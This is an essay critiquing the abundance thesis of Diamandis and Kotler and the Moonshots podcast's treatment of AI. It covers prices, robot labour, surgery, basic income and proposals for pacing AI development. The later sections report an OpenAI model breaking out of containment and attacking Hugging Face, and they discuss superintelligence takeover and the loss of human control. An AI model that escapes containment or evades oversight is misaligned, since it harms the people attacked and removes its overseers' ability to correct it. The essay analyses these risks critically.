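# The abundance thesis of the Moonshots podcast and its view of AI

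## The argument of the books and the podcast that carries it

The abundance thesis is the claim that technology can soon give everyone on Earth cheap access to food, water, energy, health care and education. Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur, and Steven Kotler, a science journalist, put it forward in their 2012 book *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*. They have since written three more books on the theme: *Bold* (2015), *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) and *We Are as Gods* (2026). Diamandis also hosts *Moonshots*, a podcast on which he and a regular panel apply the thesis to the news, most of it about artificial intelligence.

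Diamandis studied molecular genetics and aerospace engineering at MIT and earned a medical degree at Harvard, but went into the space business instead of practising medicine. He founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that offers large cash prizes for technical feats, and co-founded Singularity University, which teaches executives and graduate students about fast-improving technologies. Kotler met him in 2000 while writing about the XPRIZE for the magazine *GQ*, as Diamandis and Kotler (2012) recall in *Abundance*. Kotler now runs the Flow Research Collective, which studies and teaches peak mental performance, and this interest shapes the latest of the four books.

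*Moonshots* began in 2022 as *Moonshots and Mindsets* and had passed 260 numbered episodes by June 2026. The episode list for PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* shows two main formats. In the more common one, Diamandis and his co-hosts, who go by "the mates", discuss recent news for one to two and a half hours. The regular co-hosts are Salim Ismail, founder of the business network OpenExO; Dave Blundin, founder of the investment firm Link Ventures; and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist. The other episodes are interviews, many of them about half an hour long and recorded at Diamandis's Abundance360 Summit, including a 24-minute interview with Elon Musk in March 2026.

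Diamandis stands to gain from the technologies he discusses. He co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, a venture fund that invests in them, and sells places at the Abundance360 Summit. The show has sponsors and promotes his newsletter, and Blundin and Ismail are both partners in investment funds.

The panel relies on terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. The hosts and their guests also compare universal basic income (UBI) with universal high income (UHI), as former presidential candidate Andrew Yang did in a March 2026 episode. UBI is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, sized to cover basic needs. UHI is Musk's term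 for a future in which AI and robots let everyone have whatever goods and services they want.

### Scarcity as a problem of access

*Abundance* opens with aluminium. The metal makes up 8.3 per cent of the Earth's crust, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that it never occurs pure, and for most of history nobody could use it. It was still a luxury in the nineteenth century. At a banquet for the king of Siam, Napoleon III gave his honoured guests aluminium cutlery and the others gold. A commercial process of 1854 cut the price by 90 per cent. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found how to extract the metal with electricity, and it became cheap enough to throw away.

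In the first chapter of *Abundance*, Diamandis compares resources to oranges on a tree. A picker who has stripped the lower branches can't reach any more oranges until somebody invents a ladder. Few resources, he writes, "are truly scarce; they're mainly inaccessible". The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries over 5,000 times the energy that people used in 2008. About 97 per cent of the planet's water is salty, so a cheap way to desalinate a tiny fraction of it would end most thirst.

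This is right, but the technology that makes a resource accessible also costs money, so whether the resource becomes abundant in practice depends on how cheap access gets and how soon. Aluminium smelters, for example, still consume huge amounts of electricity, so the process of 1886 made the metal plentiful only where electricity was plentiful too.

Diamandis and Kotler answer that the means of access are themselves rapidly getting cheaper. They use "exponential technology" to mean one whose performance doubles regularly while its price falls. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady pace. *We Are as Gods* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2026) gives that pace as every eighteen months on one page and as yearly on the next. The difference matters because, over a decade, yearly doubling multiplies performance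 about a thousandfold, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it about a hundredfold.

*Abundance* adds three human forces to exponential technology. Do-it-yourself innovators are small groups that can now do what once required a government or a large company. For example, the designer Burt Rutan's firm put a crewed craft into space. Technophilanthropists are people who made fortunes in technology and spend them on global problems, as Bill Gates does with malaria. The "rising billion" are the world's poorest people, who are joining the global economy through mobile phones, the internet and small loans.

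Diamandis sets out the goal as a pyramid of human needs, modelled on that of the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The base is water, food and shelter, which means three to five litres of drinking water a day for each person, another 25 litres for washing and cooking, at least 2,000 calories, and a durable home. The middle is energy, education and access to information. Diamandis and Kotler budget 8.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day for a Nigerian household of five, enough for lights, a refrigerator, a two-ring cooker, fans and a couple of laptops. Health and freedom are at the top. The two write that all of this should be achievable within 25 years, by 2035, with changes visible in ten. Kate Vander Wiede, who reviewed the book warmly for The Christian Science Monitor, understood the goal for 2035 to include an end to world hunger.

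Kotler told Kirkus Reviews in 2012 that by "abundance" he and Diamandis meant a world in which everyone's basic needs are more or less taken care of, not Rolls-Royces and Trump Towers. They were less careful in the book's first chapter, where they promise goods and services to all who need them or "desire them."

The authors expected readers to doubt them and spend several early chapters explaining why. They argue that evolution gave people brains that watch for danger and that the media report danger constantly, so people hardly notice good news. They draw on work by Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics, on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people take when they lack time or facts. One shortcut is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and disasters come to mind easily.

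That may well explain why people underrate past progress, but it isn't evidence that a particular forecast is right. The authors also tell a story about Kahneman that should worry optimistic and pessimistic forecasters alike. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped select officers by watching candidates heave a telephone pole over a wall. The assessors felt sure of their judgements, but month after month, results from the officer school showed that those judgements predicted almost nothing. Kahneman called this misplaced confidence the illusion of validity, and two authors with a 25-year timetable for the whole world are surely at risk of it.

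AI has a modest part in the 2012 book, as one of about ten technologies listed. Kotler's example for Kirkus was Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He expected a handheld device that could diagnose anyone better than a specialist, perhaps not in five years but "certainly" in ten. No such device existed by 2022, ten years later, when IBM sold much of its Watson health business.

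An appendix to *Abundance* covers the dangers of bioterrorism, cybercrime and the loss of jobs to robotics and AI, and Diamandis concedes there that his treatment falls far short of what the subject deserves. In lines quoted in the blog post *Radical cheapness* (2012), *Abundance* puts shelf-stocking and burger-making robots less than a decade away and asks what will become of millions of blue-collar workers. Concern about wages was therefore part of the argument from the start, though a minor part.

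### The six Ds

*Bold* is a handbook for entrepreneurs, and its most durable idea is the six Ds: digitization, deception, disruption, demonetization, dematerialization and democratization. Diamandis and Kotler say a product passes through these stages once somebody turns it into data, and they use Kodak as a cautionary example.

Digitization came in 1975, when Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a camera that recorded pictures as numbers instead of on film. Its pictures were black and white and had only 0.01 megapixels, or 10,000 points, but from then on improvements in chips could also improve digital cameras.

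The authors use "deception" to describe the long period in which repeated doubling seems to produce no progress. A camera that goes from 0.01 megapixels to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08 has improved eightfold but is still useless compared with film. Managers who judge the technology by the current product conclude that they have nothing to fear.

Disruption follows when the digital product becomes good enough to take the old one's market. Kodak depended on sales of film, paper and chemicals, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Three months later, Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees.

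Demonetization is the fall of a product's price towards zero once it is digital or automated. Another digital photograph costs almost nothing, because there is no film to buy and there are no prints to develop. In 2016 Diamandis extended this idea to the cost of living. Dematerialization is the absorption of one physical product into another, as the phone absorbed the camera. Democratization is the resulting spread of the product to billions of people, because it is nearly free and comes in a device they already own.

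The scheme describes photography well, but Kodak did not simply ignore digital cameras during the deceptive years. By 2005 it led the American market for them. Its trouble was that they earned far less than film had. Demonetization helped people who take pictures but was disastrous for the company that sold them film, and workers could be in Kodak's position when the price of their labour falls.

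Kotler likes to illustrate doubling with a walk. Thirty ordinary steps take him across a room, he told Kirkus, while thirty exponential steps take him a billion metres. The arithmetic is correct, since *n* doublings multiply a quantity by 2ⁿ, and 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. But digital cameras needed only about ten doublings to displace film, because going from 0.01 to 10 megapixels is a thousandfold gain and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Consumer cameras reached 10 megapixels in the mid-2000s, about thirty years after Sasson's prototype, a rate of one doubling every three years. Another twenty doublings would give pictures of ten million megapixels, for which almost nobody has a use. So although the billionfold figure startles audiences, it is a poor guide to how much improvement a product needs or how useful its later doublings will be.

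It is less clear how far the six Ds apply beyond things made of information. The economist Allison Schrager, reviewing the book in strategy+business (*The Race Goes to the Bold*, 2015), found it heavy on anecdote and light on data. She also complained that it never explains why productivity had stayed fairly flat since the 1970s if world-changing innovations were so plentiful. One of the book's anecdotes is about Planetary Resources, the asteroid-mining company that Diamandis co-founded and for which he raised over $1.5 million from the public in 32 days. The company never mined an asteroid, and a blockchain firm bought it in 2018.

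AI is slightly more prominent in *Bold*. The authors urge entrepreneurs to build on five technologies: AI, networks and sensors, near-unlimited computing, robotics and synthetic biology. They present AI as a way to get expertise on demand.

### Adding up a smartphone

The best-known number in the argument, about $900,000, combines demonetization and dematerialization. It comes from a table at the back of *Abundance*, where Diamandis and Kotler list devices whose functions a 2011 smartphone had absorbed, among them a video camera, a music player, a GPS receiver and an encyclopedia. They add up the inflation-adjusted price of an early model of each, mostly from around 1982. Discover's *Our Wonderful Age of Abundance, in 9 Striking Infographics* (2012) gave the figure as "nearly $1 million worth of features".

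A corporate video-conferencing system, at roughly $590,000 in 2011 dollars, and an early GPS receiver, at roughly $280,000, account for almost all of the total. The other entries add up to less than $40,000.

The deeper problem is that hardly anyone paid those prices. The gain from a cheaper product is the difference between what a person would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $300 a year for video calls and now gets them free is $300 a year better off, not $590,000. For everyone who declined to buy, the launch price is closer to an upper limit on the gain than a measure of it.

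Defenders of the table can reasonably reply that it leaves things out. A phone's maps and cameras far outperform those of the early 1980s, and video calls are worth more to each user now that everyone else can answer. The total also omits memory. In a discussion of the book on the economics site Econlib (2012), one reader calculated that the 16 gigabytes in an old phone would have cost $64,000 as hard-drive space in 1992.

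The passage that Econlib quoted contains a much more modest estimate, and a better one, because it counts things that people bought. Diamandis and Kotler write that twenty years earlier, well-off Americans owned a camera, a stereo, an encyclopedia, a games console and other items that together cost over $10,000, all of which now come standard on a phone. Readers on the site objected that a family might have kept the same stereo and encyclopedia for twenty years, but replaces its phones every year or two and pays for data every month. One reader put the cost of two iPhones over five years at $6,400. I would guess that the saving is real, large for information and entertainment, and some way below $10,000 for a typical household. Another reader wished that somebody would dematerialize transport, housing, food and health care, and pointed out that surgery still takes expensive materials and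 skilled people.

### From convergence to a survival guide

*The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2020) adds the idea of convergence, in which one accelerating technology meets another. AI is its first example. Better chips make better AI, better AI helps design drugs and materials, and better materials make better chips. If this is right, forecasts that follow each technology separately will be too low.

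Their fullest illustration, in the 2026 book, is PRIMA, a two-millimetre retinal implant from Science Corporation for people who have lost their sight to macular degeneration. It draws on computing, AI, tiny electronics and new materials. Diamandis and Kotler report that in a trial with 32 patients, average eyesight improved from 20/450 to 20/160. That is a fine result, but it is only just past 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness, so "The blind can now see" is a generous summary. A product that combines several technologies can be ready only when its slowest part is, and PRIMA depends on an eighty-minute operation and a clinical trial, neither of which doubles in speed every year.

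Abundance was a prediction in 2012. *We Are as Gods*, published in April 2026, states that exponential technology "has made good on this promise", citing rises in incomes and in access to food, energy, communications, education and health care. But the 2012 goal was to meet the basic needs of every person on the planet, and these measures can rise without reaching it. By that standard, the thesis has not yet come true, though it has until 2035.

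The meaning of "abundance" has also drifted. The new book opens with endorsements of abundance from technology leaders, including Musk's prediction that "everyone will have everything they want" as the cost of goods and services falls toward zero. He is describing post-scarcity, a condition in which most goods and services are so plentiful that price no longer limits who has them. Predicting post-scarcity is a far bigger claim than predicting clean water and 8.7 kilowatt-hours a day, and evidence for the smaller claim does little to support it.

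The argument now centres on AI. Diamandis and Kotler call AI and robotics two of the central technologies behind the age of abundance. They write that computing power grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022 and is heading for hundredfold gains. Chips did not improve that fast; AI developers also bought far more of them. Growth that comes from higher spending does not fit a definition of exponential technology that requires falling prices.

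*We Are as Gods* devotes a chapter, "The Dark Side of Abundance", and an appendix of charts to the dangers, whereas *Abundance* had confined its dangers to an appendix. The final part is a guide to the reader's own mind. The book argues that people are using enormously powerful tools with brains that evolved on the savanna, and that they can train those brains to keep up. Kirkus Reviews called the book lively and worthwhile, but noted that the question of who will control these technologies was conspicuously absent.

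## How the show presents AI's promise and its dangers

Diamandis expects AI to make labour and expertise nearly free, as digital photography did for photographs. Labour and expertise go into almost everything people buy, so AI now dominates *Moonshots*. He puts the claim most plainly in episode 220, an interview with Elon Musk that he and Dave Blundin recorded at Tesla's Texas factory on 22 December 2025 and released on 6 January 2026. In the transcript from Singju Post (2026), Diamandis says that labour "becomes the cost of capex and electricity" (capex is a company's spending on equipment). Intelligence would come at a "de minimis price" (one too small to matter). Goods would then cost little more than their materials and the power to make them.

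A rough calculation shows the appeal of robot labor. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, works 5,000 hours a year for five years, and draws half a kilowatt at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. It would cost $1.20 an hour to buy and less than eight cents an hour to power. Even if repairs doubled the total and the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would do an hour's worth of human work for about $5, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The case for robot labor therefore depends less on the machine's price than on whether it can do the job without somebody watching it.

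Musk expects AI to replace office work first, because software can already do things that need only a keyboard and a mouse, while physical work has to wait for robots. He says AI could already do half or more of office jobs and that only inertia protects them. He points out that "computer" was once a job title, and that one laptop now does calculations that once took whole buildings of people. He thinks companies that still employ people will lose to companies that are entirely AI, just as a spreadsheet with a few cells worked out by hand couldn't compete with a fully automatic one.

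The comparison works for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. But a lot of office work is deciding what to calculate, winning over a client or taking the blame, and cheap spreadsheets made firms want more of that work.

### The robot surgeon

Surgery is the boldest example on the show because it requires both expertise and skilled hands. Diamandis asked when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be better than the best surgeons. Musk said three years, or four to be safe, and predicted that robot surgeons would probably outnumber human ones by then. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that there were about 1.1 million specialist surgeons in 2015, so Musk's prediction implies more than a million surgical robots by the end of 2029.

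According to Singju Post, Musk reasons that a robot's usefulness is the product of its AI software, its AI chips and its dexterity, all of which are improving exponentially. If each doubled every year, the product would grow eightfold a year and 512-fold in three years. That is still a single exponential with a faster rate, although Musk calls it a "recursive multiplicable triple exponential".

By Musk's formula, a robot with software a hundred times better and the same clumsy hands is a hundred times more useful, but those hands still couldn't repair a torn artery. A robot surgeon, like the PRIMA implant, can't be ready until its slowest-developing part is, and for the robot that part is probably dexterity. The formula also counts some gains twice, because better chips help mainly by running better software.

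The "recursive" part is Optimus robots building more Optimus robots, which Musk admits is "not right now but will be". This would increase the number of robots but wouldn't improve their surgical skill.

Diamandis argues more convincingly from experience. He says patients should ask a surgeon how many times they have done the operation, and robots could pool their experience so that each had in effect done all of them. No human profession can do that. But the first patients would be treated by robots with little or no shared experience. Regulators will also want to know how those patients are doing months later.

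Musk's precedent is LASIK, in which a machine reshapes the eye with a laser, a task nobody would want a doctor to do freehand. Abdominal surgery is harder to automate because LASIK involves one precisely measured step on a small, accessible surface, while organs in the abdomen move, bleed and differ between patients. In July 2025, Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders without human help. The result is encouraging but still far from surgery on a living patient, since the organs came from dead pigs.

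Blundin asked who would get the robot surgeon if Tesla had made only the first 10,000. Musk avoided the question, replying that people don't understand how many robots there will be. Later he said robots would go from scarce to plentiful in about five years. During those years, somebody has to decide who goes first. Diamandis imagines the best surgeon working in villages across Africa for the cost of the machine and its electricity, but a village clinic would still need anaesthetics, sterile instruments, blood and a steady power supply.

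Diamandis concluded that people shouldn't go to medical school, and Musk agreed that it would be pointless, except perhaps for social reasons. An American surgeon trains for at least nine years after college. If students take this advice and robot surgeons arrive ten years late, the shortage of surgeons that Musk complains about will get worse.

### Choosing optimism

For Diamandis, optimism is partly a forecast and partly a duty. In episode 220 he asks how the world can head towards "Star Trek and not Terminator", meaning a future in which technology has ended want rather than one in which machines hunt people. He explains his reasoning in his newsletter of 30 November 2026, *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026). As in *Abundance*, he starts from the brain's bias towards bad news, which he says gets ten times more attention than good news. Fear then releases stress chemicals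 that, as the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has shown, take the prefrontal cortex "offline". That region plans and solves problems, so fear makes people worse at thinking about the future when they most need to do it well.

Arnsten's research does show that stress weakens the prefrontal cortex, but much of it concerns animals under acute stress that they can't control. Someone who has worried about AI for a year is in a different state. The tenfold figure also looks far too high. Claire Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023 that, across about 105,000 variations of stories on the website Upworthy, each extra negative word in a headline raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. Clicks aren't the same as attention, but a tenfold bias should have a larger effect on them.

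Fear can also push people to deal with a danger. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

To show how gloomy Americans are, Diamandis told Musk that 45 per cent would rather live in the past and only 14 per cent in the future, which he called "insane". The numbers are correct and come from Pew Research Center's *Far more Americans say they'd like to live in the past* (2025), a survey of 9,916 adults. He dated the survey to mid-December, but Pew conducted it in July and early August and published the results on 11 December.

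The survey question was about hypothetical time travel and did not mention AI. Forty-five per cent of respondents chose the past and 40 per cent chose the present. More than half of those who chose the past wanted to go back less than 50 years, to a time that many of them remember, so Diamandis's remark that they "never read history" is unfair. In the same survey, 68 per cent felt hopeful about the future and 60 per cent felt scared, so many evidently felt both.

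Diamandis also argues that societies steer towards whatever they picture, as motorcyclists ride into the obstacle they stare at. But societies, like riders, still have to notice dangers to avoid them. The idea is more plausible when applied to AI itself. The notes to his June 2026 debate with the physicist Brian Keating, Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026), suggest that dystopian training data may make AI more dangerous. Language models learn from stories about murderous machines, and researchers can test the effect by leaving those stories out of the training data.

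Musk says that an optimist who is wrong has a better quality of life than a pessimist who is right. That is sensible advice for a listener who can't affect the outcome, but bad advice for people who run AI companies, because other people suffer if they are wrong.

Diamandis is less patient with critics than with frightened listeners. On Into the Impossible, Keating asked him about Adam Becker, a physicist turned journalist who argues that the technology billionaires' utopia will end in dystopia. Diamandis replied, "What a loser", then pointed to falling child mortality, doubled life expectancy and rising literacy, and called technology the only force that turns scarcity into abundance.

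The record is impressive, but "only" is too strong. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease lasted until the late 1970s, when an international campaign got vaccine to the last places that had it. The campaign needed governments as well as better vaccines and needles.

Diamandis does invite guests who worry about AI. In June 2023 Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, appeared in an episode billed as an "urgent wake-up call". According to PHD Ventures' listing, the two discussed whether humanity needs saving from AI and spent nearly the last 20 minutes on how to govern it. Musk, who shares most of Diamandis's hopes, also pressed him in episode 220. Asked how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk said "Why not both?" and predicted that both would happen.

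### From "impossible" to pacing the frontier

Diamandis's view on slowing AI down changed within a year. In episode 220, Blundin said there was no prospect of a deliberate slowdown. Diamandis said, "No, it's impossible", and brought up China. Musk said he used to recommend slowing down but had decided it was pointless, and that he would rather take part and steer.

According to Singju Post's transcript, he plans to steer AI by building it to care about truth, curiosity and beauty. Truth would keep it sane, unlike HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which killed its crew to satisfy contradictory orders. Curiosity would make it look after people, because they are more interesting than rocks. This is weak protection, since scientists find laboratory mice interesting and still experiment on them. Blundin added that AI is "not a force of nature" and that people can direct it to any outcome they want.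 If so, it is unclear why they can't also choose how fast it develops.

By August 2026 Diamandis was worried about a public backlash. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (Diamandis, 2026), he reported that 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community. He called the backlash "economic, not philosophical" and wrote that "nobody cares about alignment". He argued that people want affordable lives and resent watching executives get rich. His remedy, which came from a reader called Farzad, was for technology companies to prove the abundance thesis in health, housing, education and the cost of living, because safety pledges would not be enough.

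Money is surely a large part of why trust broke down, but two of the five reasons Diamandis lists concern safety and openness. One is that an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the other is that outsiders can't inspect closed models. Cheaper health care would not settle either complaint. Another of his readers suggested a better answer to both, which was to give people ways to verify what companies tell them so that they don't need to trust them.

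The public would also struggle to notice the results he offers so far. For example, AI-designed proteins bind to their targets 22 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with a human baseline of 10 to 15 per cent. That helps laboratories now and may help patients in some years.

The same newsletter contains evidence against the claim that slowing AI is "impossible". Diamandis notes that Sam Altman had paused OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, because safety work couldn't keep up. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can catch up, even though he thinks AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years and bring "a world of abundance".

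Diamandis agreed on 30 November. He promises ten steps in his newsletter's summary but eight in the heading above the list. The newsletter begins with goals, pace and measurement.

One proposal is to publish an AI's objective function, the quantity its training tries to maximise, and its constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. Diamandis wants the objective to be the abundance thesis's goal of basic goods and services for every person on Earth. That goal leaves out freedom, which he and Kotler put at the top of their pyramid in 2012, and an AI that ran everyone's life could satisfy it. Writing down a goal also doesn't make a model adopt it, because training rewards only what developers can measure.

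Diamandis wants laboratories to pace frontier AI development deliberately without stopping it abruptly, and he backs two proposals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal log-perplexity figures on 22 November and suggested that every laboratory track the same measure. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to each word that actually comes next, so a lower score means better prediction. Laboratories would agree not to go below certain scores until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Musk proposes that rival laboratories test each new model before its release.

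A shared number is better than a vague promise to be careful, but the score depends on the text used, so everyone would have to use the same text. It also measures only pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. The training that Altman paused in August comes later, so a limit on log-perplexity would not directly restrain it. Rivals have good reason to look for flaws in each other's models, but equally good reason to exaggerate them. The objection from episode 220 also still stands unless Chinese laboratories join in.

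Diamandis writes that every leading laboratory should commit real computing power to alignment and publish the share each quarter. He recalls that OpenAI pledged 20 per cent in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team that was meant to receive it in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received that share, which is a strong argument for quarterly figures.

He also wants independent evaluators to give every leading model a standard alignment score. Only partial measures exist so far. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, and in summer 2026 it gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+, and gave xAI and DeepSeek an F. A benchmark called MASK tests honesty, and Anthropic's Petri tool automates alignment audits. A single score would make models easy to compare, which would also make it tempting to game. Still, these requests are much more specific than anything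 in episode 220, and outsiders could check whether companies had met them.

### The dispute with Yuval Noah Harari

Diamandis wrote the November newsletter after watching the historian Yuval Noah Harari talk with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). Harari had argued at Davos in January that AI is an agent that learns and decides for itself, not merely a tool, according to dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He therefore objects to the laboratories' bet, which Diamandis quotes him describing as "we will create gods and they will be our slaves". Harari's objection is that "if they are really gods, they will not remain your slaves".

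Diamandis calls this a false choice. He argues that a superintelligence could have interests of its own and still support people, as a mother cares for a far less capable infant. He takes the comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, but Hinton was describing something he hoped developers could build into AI. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent. In 2024, Hinton put the existential threat from AI at more than 50 per cent, as quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

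The reply also concedes most of Harari's point, since a mother is not her baby's servant. When Harari says that lasting human control of a superintelligence is "inherently improbable", Diamandis answers "Maybe", and adds that control alone was never the goal because alignment comes first. The two men mostly agree that people may lose control, but differ over how much that matters.

Keeping control of AI matters because it lets people correct the mistake if alignment goes wrong. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that, with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) takes a more moderate view, describing most current language models as "pretty well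 aligned" but remaining very worried about future ones. On either view, it would be rash to give up control just because today's models behave well.

In August, Harari said that AI would probably surpass people within ten years and take over if current trends continued, but that governments could still prevent a takeover, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). He said that company heads who call a takeover inevitable relieve themselves of responsibility for it.

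Diamandis says Harari believes abundance will come either to AI or to humanity, and replies that both can have it. He argues that an AI that wants more energy would have good reason to help build fusion reactors and solar power in space, which would make food, water and health care cheaper for everyone.

This could well happen, because heavy demand from one buyer can pay for the factories and experience that make a technology cheap for everyone, as German subsidies did for solar panels. But an AI's interest in more energy does not determine who gets it. Musk puts average American electricity use at about 500 gigawatts. If AI used 25 of those, everyone else would have 475. If AI then helped double the supply to 1,000 gigawatts while its own use rose to 600, everyone else would have only 400.

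Blundin expects computing to use most of the energy in an abundant future. He sees no harm in this because he thinks people will want computing more than extra physical power. They would benefit if the computers worked for them. Musk conceded in episode 220 that people who blame data centres for today's rising prices are "not entirely wrong".

Who gets the energy will depend on who owns the power stations, what AI companies have to pay for electricity and what governments require of them. Diamandis comes close to saying this when he writes that "the real point is authorship", meaning that people must set the goals of the machines they build. But the machines' owners may want different goals from everyone else.

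## Income and purpose when machines do the work

Most people get their share of what the economy produces by working. If machines do the work, that share has to reach them some other way, and the hosts and guests of *Moonshots* disagree about how.

Musk expects universal high income to come mainly from falling prices. In Singju Post's transcript of episode 220, he reasons that prices will fall because AI and robots will raise output faster than governments can raise the money supply. He made the same argument about prices in late 2025, when he said that only AI and robotics could solve America's debt problem (Fortune, 2025). He thinks governments are too slow to manage AI but can send people cheques, as they did during the pandemic, so nobody will starve. He still expects unrest along the way and admits that "it's not like I got this all figured out."

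Diamandis likewise says universal high income would come from falling prices, not from taxing and redistributing, and he wondered whether "universal high stuff" would be a better name. But he said that although companies that no longer pay for labour could make enormous profits, somebody has to have the money to buy what they sell. He asked Musk whether the government would tax those profits and hand them out, and Musk replied with advice about retirement saving. Diamandis worries most about the next three to seven years, before prices have fallen far.

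Diamandis was more willing to predict cash payments in 2018. *Diamandis offers his view of the future in Distinguished Speakers Series talk* (Johnson, 2018) quotes him telling an audience in Buffalo that "we're going to see universal basic income". He predicted that machines would take over the work people do to survive, leaving people the work they do for meaning.

In March 2026, Diamandis asked Musk again how universal high income would arrive. Musk answered, "We're basically just issuing money to people" (transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He also predicted that the economy would be ten times its current size in ten years and that money would eventually stop being relevant.

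### What falling prices can do

Musk's argument is a version of a formula that economists have used for over a century, P = MV/Y. P is the price level, M the money supply, V the number of times each dollar changes hands in a year, and Y the output of goods and services. If output doubles, the money supply grows by half and V stays the same, prices fall by a quarter, to 1.5/2 = 0.75 of their earlier level.

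A household with a steady income can now buy a third more (1/0.75 = 1.33), while one that has lost all its income still can't buy anything. The first household's gain is real, but the economy is producing twice as much. Total income in dollars has grown by half, so that household's share of it has shrunk by a third, with the difference going to others.

V doesn't always stay the same, either. In 2020 the American money supply grew by about a quarter, but consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent, partly because people held on to the money. Prices jumped later. The formula works better over decades than over the three to seven years that worry Diamandis.

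Universal high income therefore needs transfers, shared ownership of the machines, or prices of zero, because somebody with no money can't afford even an hour of robot labour at $5. Most things are unlikely to become free. Diamandis himself expects goods to cost about as much as their materials and electricity, and robots can't make more land in the middle of a city.

Musk's cheques are a transfer, and they could be large if the economy grows tenfold in ten years, as he forecasts. That is growth of about 26 per cent a year. If the velocity of money (V) is steady, the money supply could grow at the same rate without raising prices. The American money supply is roughly $22 trillion, so 26 per cent growth would add $5.7 trillion in the first year, or about $21,000 for each of the country's 267 million adults. At an ordinary growth rate of 2.5 per cent, the amount per adult would be about $2,000.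 Both figures are upper limits, because banks create most new money when they lend.

Funding the cheques with new money is still redistribution. Without the new money, prices would have fallen and people with savings would have gained. The cheques move that gain from savers to everyone. They also stop the fall in prices, so Musk can't count on the full benefit of both the cheques and falling prices.

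### The retirement remark

In episode 220, Musk advised against worrying about "squirreling money away for retirement". He said it won't matter in 10 or 20 years if what he and the hosts had been saying is true.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, contrasted the remark with a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had put aside three months of expenses. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* objected that saving does little harm if Musk is right and protects people if he is wrong. Someone who gives up some holidays to save $500 a month for 20 years, at 4 per cent a year after inflation, would have about $183,000 to live on if Musk is wrong.

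Standard economics gives Musk's view a little support, because people who expect to be much richer later have reason to spend more now. But economists also advise saving against bad luck, and Musk's own price formula favors saving. If prices fall by a quarter, each dollar held in cash buys a third more. Shares could do better still, because in an economy where profits replace wages, a retirement account may be an ordinary family's only stake in the machines.

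Two months later, in episode 236, a listener asked Diamandis about retiring. Instead of following the advice, he asked whether she had saved enough, since new treatments might let a 65-year-old whose savings would last until 80 live to 120.

### Yang's case for a basic income first

Andrew Yang campaigned for president in 2020 on a basic income of $1,000 a month. In *Andrew Yang* (2026), episode 236 of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he says universal basic income would probably have to come before universal high income. He asks how a 50-year-old middle manager with a mortgage and two children gets from a lost job to a house full of helpful robots. Falling prices don't help much with that mortgage, because the monthly payment stays the same.

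Yang thinks the job losses will come fast. The head of a listed technology company told him it would dismiss 15 per cent of its workers, another 20 per cent two years later and 20 per cent more two years after that, leaving 54 per cent of the original staff. One unnamed executive is weak evidence for a whole economy, but Yang also pointed to the payments company Block, whose shares rose 24 per cent after it laid off 4,000 people, a gain other chief executives will have noticed.

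Diamandis suggested that basic income or stimulus cheques would cover the first one to three years, cheap or free basic services would arrive between about the third year and the eighth, and abundance would follow. Yang called this timetable "very, very optimistic" and said he would happily take a basic income within three years. In his newsletter piece *UBI, UHI & The Race Between Utopia and Dystopia*, Diamandis (2026) attributed the timetable to Yang, presenting it as a prediction that "stopped me cold", and Basic Income Earth Network's *Peter Diamandis promotes Andrew Yang, UBI, and Scott Santens* repeated the attribution. Readers could easily conclude that Yang, America's best-known campaigner for basic income, expects one by 2029, when he had only said that he would welcome it.

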